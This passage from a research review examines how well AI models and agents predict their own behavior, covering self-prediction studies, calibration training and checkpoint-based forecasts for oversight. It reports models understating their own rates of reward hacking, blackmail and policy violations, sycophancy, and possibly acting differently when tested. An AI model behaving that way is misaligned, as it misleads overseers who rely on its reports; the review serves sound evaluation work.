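However, the sample is very small. Each correlation for a single model uses seven conditions, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.75. Each average covers 11 model entries. If their errors were independent, the standard error would be about 0.12 for each average and 0.17 for the difference between two unrelated averages, so a difference of 0.20 would not be surprising. These estimates are rough because the entries share tasks and some are the same model with reasoning on and off. Blandfort and Pawar give no interval for either difference.

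The two measures also come from the same recorded conversations, so they are not independent evidence. On separate development data, asking about agents in general scored slightly higher than asking "what would you do?" on both measures, at 0.06 against −0.01 for violations and 0.25 against 0.22 for transfers. On the test data, other models' predictions about themselves matched the target's behavior about as well as its own predictions did, or better. Asking "what would you do?" may have produced better predictions than the general question, but there is little sign that those predictions were specific to the model.

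The low scores don't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, either. In PropensityBench and the airline tasks, the models saw only the opening state. An airline conversation could last 40 steps, and its outcome depended partly on what the simulated customer said. The paper's appendix on these evaluations therefore leaves open whether the models lacked self-knowledge or just couldn't predict the interaction. Difficulty predicting the interaction doesn't explain the forecasts in the blackmail scenarios, where the prompt contained the full set of emails and models still often predicted a rate of 0%.

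For those scenarios, running the model on newly written situations predicted its behavior better than asking it did. The resulting rates correlated at 0.56 with its behavior in the real test (95% interval 0.46 to 0.68). But the correlation averaged only 0.14 across all nine evaluations, so this method isn't a dependable substitute for testing the actual behavior.

### The flattering bias

Models predicted less bad behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower (95% interval 11 to 19) when they were given only a description, and 9 points lower (7 to 12) when they were given the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but the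 bias was in the direction they had predicted beforehand.

Part of the difference may come from how models interpret the question. A model asked what it would do often states a rule, such as "I would not", and predicts 0%, but the same model is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Explaining the test to a model can also lower its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% when given a vague description of the behavior, but 0% when told that it meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

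Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the understatement, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. With only a description, the average error was 27 percentage points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. On reward hacking, answers to the general question overstated the rate by 31 points, while answers about the model itself understated it by only 2. So a developer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave can't rely on replacing "you" with "an AI agent" in the question.

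### When training changes the behavior

Training a model on records of its own behavior can improve its self-predictions, but it can also change the behavior, so a model that learned the records perfectly could still predict its current behavior wrongly. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they would answer "yes" to various kinds of question. The training shifted the models' bias toward "yes", which is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when doing so requires "yes" rather than "no". The average shift was 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B.

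The change can also make a model easier for outsiders to predict. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-predictions and its behavior rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between Llama's behavior and the average behavior of other models, which doesn't depend on Llama's self-predictions, rose by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore have come from Llama behaving more like other models.

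Training on single answers raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its predicted rates in the behavioral evaluations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can get much better at predicting one response without learning how it tends to behave across situations.

### Whether the advantage shrinks with length

None of these experiments measured the model's advantage over an outsider at several answer lengths while keeping the property and the type of prompt the same. Even if one had, a shrinking advantage could be misleading. Suppose a model predicts each word of its answer with 80% accuracy, given the words before it, and an outsider does so with 60% accuracy. The model's advantage in predicting the whole answer exactly is then 20 percentage points for one word, about 25 for five words and about 10 for ten, although its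 advantage on each word stays the same.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on compositional depth. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states that either that model or another produced from the question alone. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly found that Qwen and Llama models trained to judge answers to exam questions predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own.

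Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of the model's own states. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a sign that one model knew the answer usually applied to the other too. When they tested the probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on mathematics. This selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because a probe that detects whether the outside model knows the answer will be wrong on every such question. But that can happen only if the states contain some information specific to each model.

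Mathematics problems usually need more steps than recalling a fact, so this result is consistent with an advantage that shrinks as the number of steps grows. Another possible explanation is that, although models differ in which facts they have memorized, the same mathematics problems are hard for them for the same reasons. The experiment also tested what probes could read from the models, not what the models could report.

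The evidence better supports the view that models have an advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior only on certain short tasks than the view that this advantage declines steadily with length. Models have no consistent advantage in predicting their response to doubt, their judgments of grammar or the effects of edits, even though all of these can involve very short answers. The advantage is clearest when a model can compute its answer immediately and other models would often answer differently, as when it continues a list of animals. Models may judge grammar too similarly for this advantage to appear, because they share so much knowledge of English. Other models would often act differently from an agent over a long run, but the agent can't compute its later actions before it knows how the environment will respond.

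## Getting usable forecasts from agents

### Shorter forecasts, renewed after each observation

An agent can restrict each forecast to its next few steps, then make a new one once it has seen their results. This limits errors about the environment, and each new forecast takes only one more question. The main drawback is that someone who has to approve a plan in advance needs a forecast before there are any results to observe.

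An agent's updated forecasts of its final success are of limited use during a run. In the web-research experiments of Li and colleagues, 62% of all runs failed, compared with 68% of those in which the agent's confidence was below 80% at the halfway point. Stopping those runs would therefore have been little better than stopping runs at random. When confidence was measured at the end instead, about 95% of runs below the same threshold had failed, but these made up only 46% of all failures. Halfway forecasts were more informative on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, perhaps because agents changed their approach less often on these tasks.

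Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent paused to reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run. In the other, it finished the run and started again if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. But restarting is safe only when a failed run does no lasting damage, as with a web search but not with deleting files.

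A forecast that goes only as far as the next checkpoint, such as whether the next test will pass, depends less on choices the agent hasn't made yet. The evidence for such forecasts is indirect and comes mainly from tests in which models predicted what would happen in simulated worlds and stayed about as accurate over time if they received real feedback.

### Probabilities for checkable outcomes

An agent's description of its next 40 actions will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if the task succeeds. If the agent instead gives the probability of a checkable result, it doesn't have to predict which of many routes it will take. But the person asking has to define the result precisely, and learns less about how the agent will reach it.

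*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested forecasts of this kind. Six frontier models read recent research papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each one, the model set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the chance that the result would pass it. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a baseline that used only the pass rate of experiments on the other papers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low on average, so overconfidence isn't universal among recent models.

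Designing an experiment gave a model no measurable advantage in forecasting its result over a new instance of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better score, 0.179, but required all six to read everything. A separate agent ran the experiments, so the study supports this forecast format but doesn't test how well agents predict their own actions.

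A forecast can come true or not depending on its threshold. Four of the proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. The three with a threshold of 5 points passed, but the one with 8 points didn't. A threshold is therefore most useful when it is set at the point where the result would change someone's decision.

Models may find it easier to make comparisons than to estimate absolute rates. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would make them misbehave more often. The answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with the models' behavior, compared with 0.04 for direct estimates of a rate. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that models have some success at picking the better of two machine-learning programs without running either, and attributes this to understanding the data rather than judging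 by the code's complexity.

### Rehearsals and repeated trials

An agent can rehearse the whole task in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where actions have no outside effects. People can then observe what the agent and the environment do instead of predicting it, but the rehearsal takes about as much work as the task, and someone has to build the sandbox. The rehearsal can also miss problems where the copy differs from the real environment, such as a package that is installed in the sandbox but missing on the real machine. An agent might also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, a possibility Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule out in their evaluations.

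There is little direct evidence on how well rehearsals predict real runs. The closest evidence is from Blandfort and Pawar, whose runs on newly written situations predicted behavior only weakly, despite being the most resource-intensive of their 15 methods. Basing the new situations on the exact test items didn't help. These results are a reason to rehearse the actual task rather than test the agent on similar ones.

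A single rehearsal shows only one of the ways a run could go. Repeating it gives an estimate of the success rate, but the estimate improves slowly. Four successes in five trials are consistent with a true rate from about 38% to 96%, and 16 in 20 with a rate from about 58% to 92%. Even ten successes in a row don't rule out a substantial risk of failure, because an agent that fails 26% of the time would succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

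When nobody can check the result, repeated runs can still show how often the agent reaches the same answer, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. Li and colleagues compared several measures of agreement across eight runs with the confidence an agent stated at the end of one run. Stated confidence took far less compute and was better at separating right from wrong answers on both web-search benchmarks. One of the agreement measures did better on the expert-level questions.

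In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) avoid most of the computation needed for repeated runs by training a separate forecaster. It reads one chain of thought and predicts how often the model would give the same answer again. To create the training data, they ran the model ten times on each question. The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. The experiments used small models answering reasoning questions, so they don't show whether the method works for agents.

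### An outside forecaster with a record

An outside analyst can use the results of an agent's past runs to correct the agent's mistaken predictions about itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, an outside analyst used these results better than the models themselves did. The main difficulty is collecting enough runs on similar tasks, and the results can become outdated when the model or its tools change.

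The outside forecaster can be a simple curve instead of a language model. Kaddour and colleagues fitted one that converts stated probabilities into ones that match observed success rates. It reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, from 0.42 to 0.01 for forecasts GPT-5.2 Codex made after finishing its work. Asking the model to look for bugs first only reduced the error to 0.30, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But such a curve can't improve the ranking of tasks. The bug-finding prompt may improve it for Gemini and Claude, because it lowered their forecasts more for failing patches than for working ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

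Better probabilities might also help an agent decide which tasks to attempt. Barkan and colleagues found that models chose programming contracts roughly rationally, given their own estimates of success. Their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

If there is no record of a model's own behavior, the measured behavior of other models can help predict it. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behavior of the other models correlated at 0.53 with the target's, higher than the score for any question they asked the target itself. But the correlation was −0.09 for how often an airline agent broke company policy, a behavior that varies a lot between models.

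An outside forecaster with access to a model's internal states can also use information that the agent doesn't report. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether agents would complete Bash, SQL and Python tasks. The probes predicted success better than methods based on the agents' output and needed no repeated runs.

### Training confidence against outcomes

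Training can also improve an agent's own forecasts. In October 2026, Hathidara described a method that trains an agent's confidence at every step to match the final outcome. If a Qwen2.5-7B agent gave itself a 70% chance of completing a task and later succeeded, the confidence part of its reward was 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91. If it failed, that part was 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Under this rule, an agent gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability.

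On recorded runs, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from near chance to 0.68 on household tasks, 0.72 on text adventures and 0.85 in an online store. Some of the gain came from recognizing how far a run had progressed. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the scores fell to 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

Confidence can also seem informative just because some tasks are easier than others. Hathidara restricts which steps the AUROC compares in order to separate these effects from foresight about a particular attempt.

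| Comparison | What can raise the AUROC |
|---|---|
| Steps from all successful attempts with steps from all failed ones | Task difficulty, depth in the run, foresight |
| The same, with each task's average confidence in place of individual values | Task difficulty |
| Steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task | Depth in the run, foresight |
| The same, but only at the same step number | Foresight |

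Suppose an agent completes an easy task in five of six attempts and a hard one in one of six. If it always states 80% confidence on the easy task and 20% on the hard one, its overall AUROC is 0.83. Within each task the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent states the same confidence for the attempts that succeed and those that fail.

The recorded data had only one attempt per task, so Hathidara made these comparisons on an agent trained live on household tasks. With four versions of the reward, the overall AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had therefore learned to predict, before receiving any feedback, which tasks it would fail. Within tasks, however, the AUROC over the first three steps did not improve significantly. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In the text adventures, the agent got somewhat better at telling its successful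 attempts from its failed ones early on, but Hathidara couldn't determine whether the confidence reward was the cause.

The live training took 2,880 runs for each version of the reward. It cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, so much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Such training could help someone choose which tasks to give an agent, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt underway.

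### Training on self-modeling data

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues trained models more broadly to predict their own behavior. An auxiliary model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, and the model in training answered both versions, which showed whether each edit changed its answer. Reinforcement learning on questions about these results improved average self-prediction skill in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct replies, didn't transfer reliably to other types of question.

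A second set of training data covers conversations with several turns, in which another model plays the user and simulates tool responses. The auxiliary model edits a finished conversation at a point it chooses, for example by changing what a tool returned. The model in training then replays the conversation from that point to the end, and a judge scores how strongly it shows a behavior such as self-preservation, from 1 to 10. The example enters the training set only if the edit has its intended effect, either moving the score across the line between 5 and 6 or leaving it on the same side. In training, the model must predict the new score without seeing either full conversation.

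This addresses a model's errors about how an early change will affect its later behavior. It takes a lot of computation because each example requires at least one replay and often several attempts at an edit. Training on these conversations alone raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on the benchmark of single-turn questions but lowered those of Qwen3-8B. The benchmark doesn't test forecasts of long interactions, so the gains don't show that the models got better at forecasting them.

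Zeng and colleagues mostly used labels from before training, which could become outdated as the model's behavior changed. They also tried updating the labels during training and found no significant difference in performance. This suggests that outdated labels weren't a major problem for their method, although Blandfort and Pawar's training did change some models' behavior substantially.

### Forecasts that change the behavior

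If a forecast stays in an agent's context, it becomes part of the input for every later action. An agent that predicted a task would take 40 steps might stop checking its work at step 40, or keep following a plan it would otherwise have dropped. The forecast could then come true partly because the agent made it.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with questionnaires. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular kind of situation, then tested their behavior. For sycophancy, or giving in to social pressure, stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.47 when both were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations.

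The models' answers to the questionnaire were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior wasn't (−0.02). This suggests that including the questionnaire in the conversation changed how the models behaved. The effect depended on the task. For honesty, measured by how models stated and revised their confidence, the correlation between attitude and behavior fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. These tasks were much shorter than a typical agent's run, so the effect on a long plan could be larger or smaller.

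Kocielnik and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports in one session and testing behavior in another. For an agent, this means asking a new instance for the forecast and not showing that forecast to the instance that does the work. A developer may still want to keep a plan in the agent's context so that the agent follows it. In that case, past runs are a fair guide only if the agent had its plan in context during those runs too.

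### A forecast for a 40-step task

Suppose a company wants an agent to move 12,000 customer records to a new database, which should take about 40 tool calls. A manager asks the agent what it will do and how confident it is that the move will succeed. The agent lists 40 steps and says 90%. The list will probably be wrong after the first unexpected error message. The 90% is also ambiguous, because the manager hasn't said whether a move that garbles a few names would count as a success.

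The manager could instead ask a new instance for the probability of each result below, assuming that all earlier checkpoints have passed.

| Checkpoint | Result to check | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | A test machine can restore all 12,000 records from a new backup | 95% |
| Step 20 | All records load into a test copy of the new database without errors | 85% |
| Step 32 | An automatic comparison finds no differences between the old and new records | 90% |
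| Step 40 | The live website passes 50 login and order tests with the new database | 90% |

The chance of passing all four checkpoints is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 65%. Multiplying is valid even if the checkpoints aren't independent, because each forecast assumes the earlier ones were passed. The gap between 65% and the original 90% gives the manager a reason to ask which steps are most likely to fail.

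At each checkpoint, software records the actual result and the manager asks for new forecasts. Say the first two checkpoints pass, but the agent notices unusual characters in customers' names and lowers its forecast for the third from 90% to 70%. The comparison then finds differences, so the third checkpoint fails. Under the Brier score, the original forecast has an error of 0.9² = 0.81 and the updated one 0.7² = 0.49, so the update was an improvement. The fourth forecast gets no score because it assumed the third checkpoint would pass.

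A scoring rule in the prompt doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to be accurate. It becomes useful when a developer trains the agent on the scores or the manager collects them over many tasks. If outcomes the agent rated 85% likely have happened only 60% of the time, the manager should use 60% for similar forecasts.

The manager can rely on the completed checks for what they test, and on restrictions enforced by software, such as one that blocks the agent from changing the live database until the comparison passes. The manager could then approve the first 32 steps, which only affect copies, and decide about the live switch after seeing the results. The 65% is a reasonable estimate if similar forecasts have been accurate for the same model, tools and kind of task.

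The manager shouldn't rely on the agent to follow the steps it lists or keep its promise to leave the live database alone. Rising confidence during the run isn't good evidence that the run is going well. Even an accurate forecast of a 65% chance of success leaves a 35% chance of failure, so before approving the live switch, the manager should make sure the company has tested a way to return to the old database.
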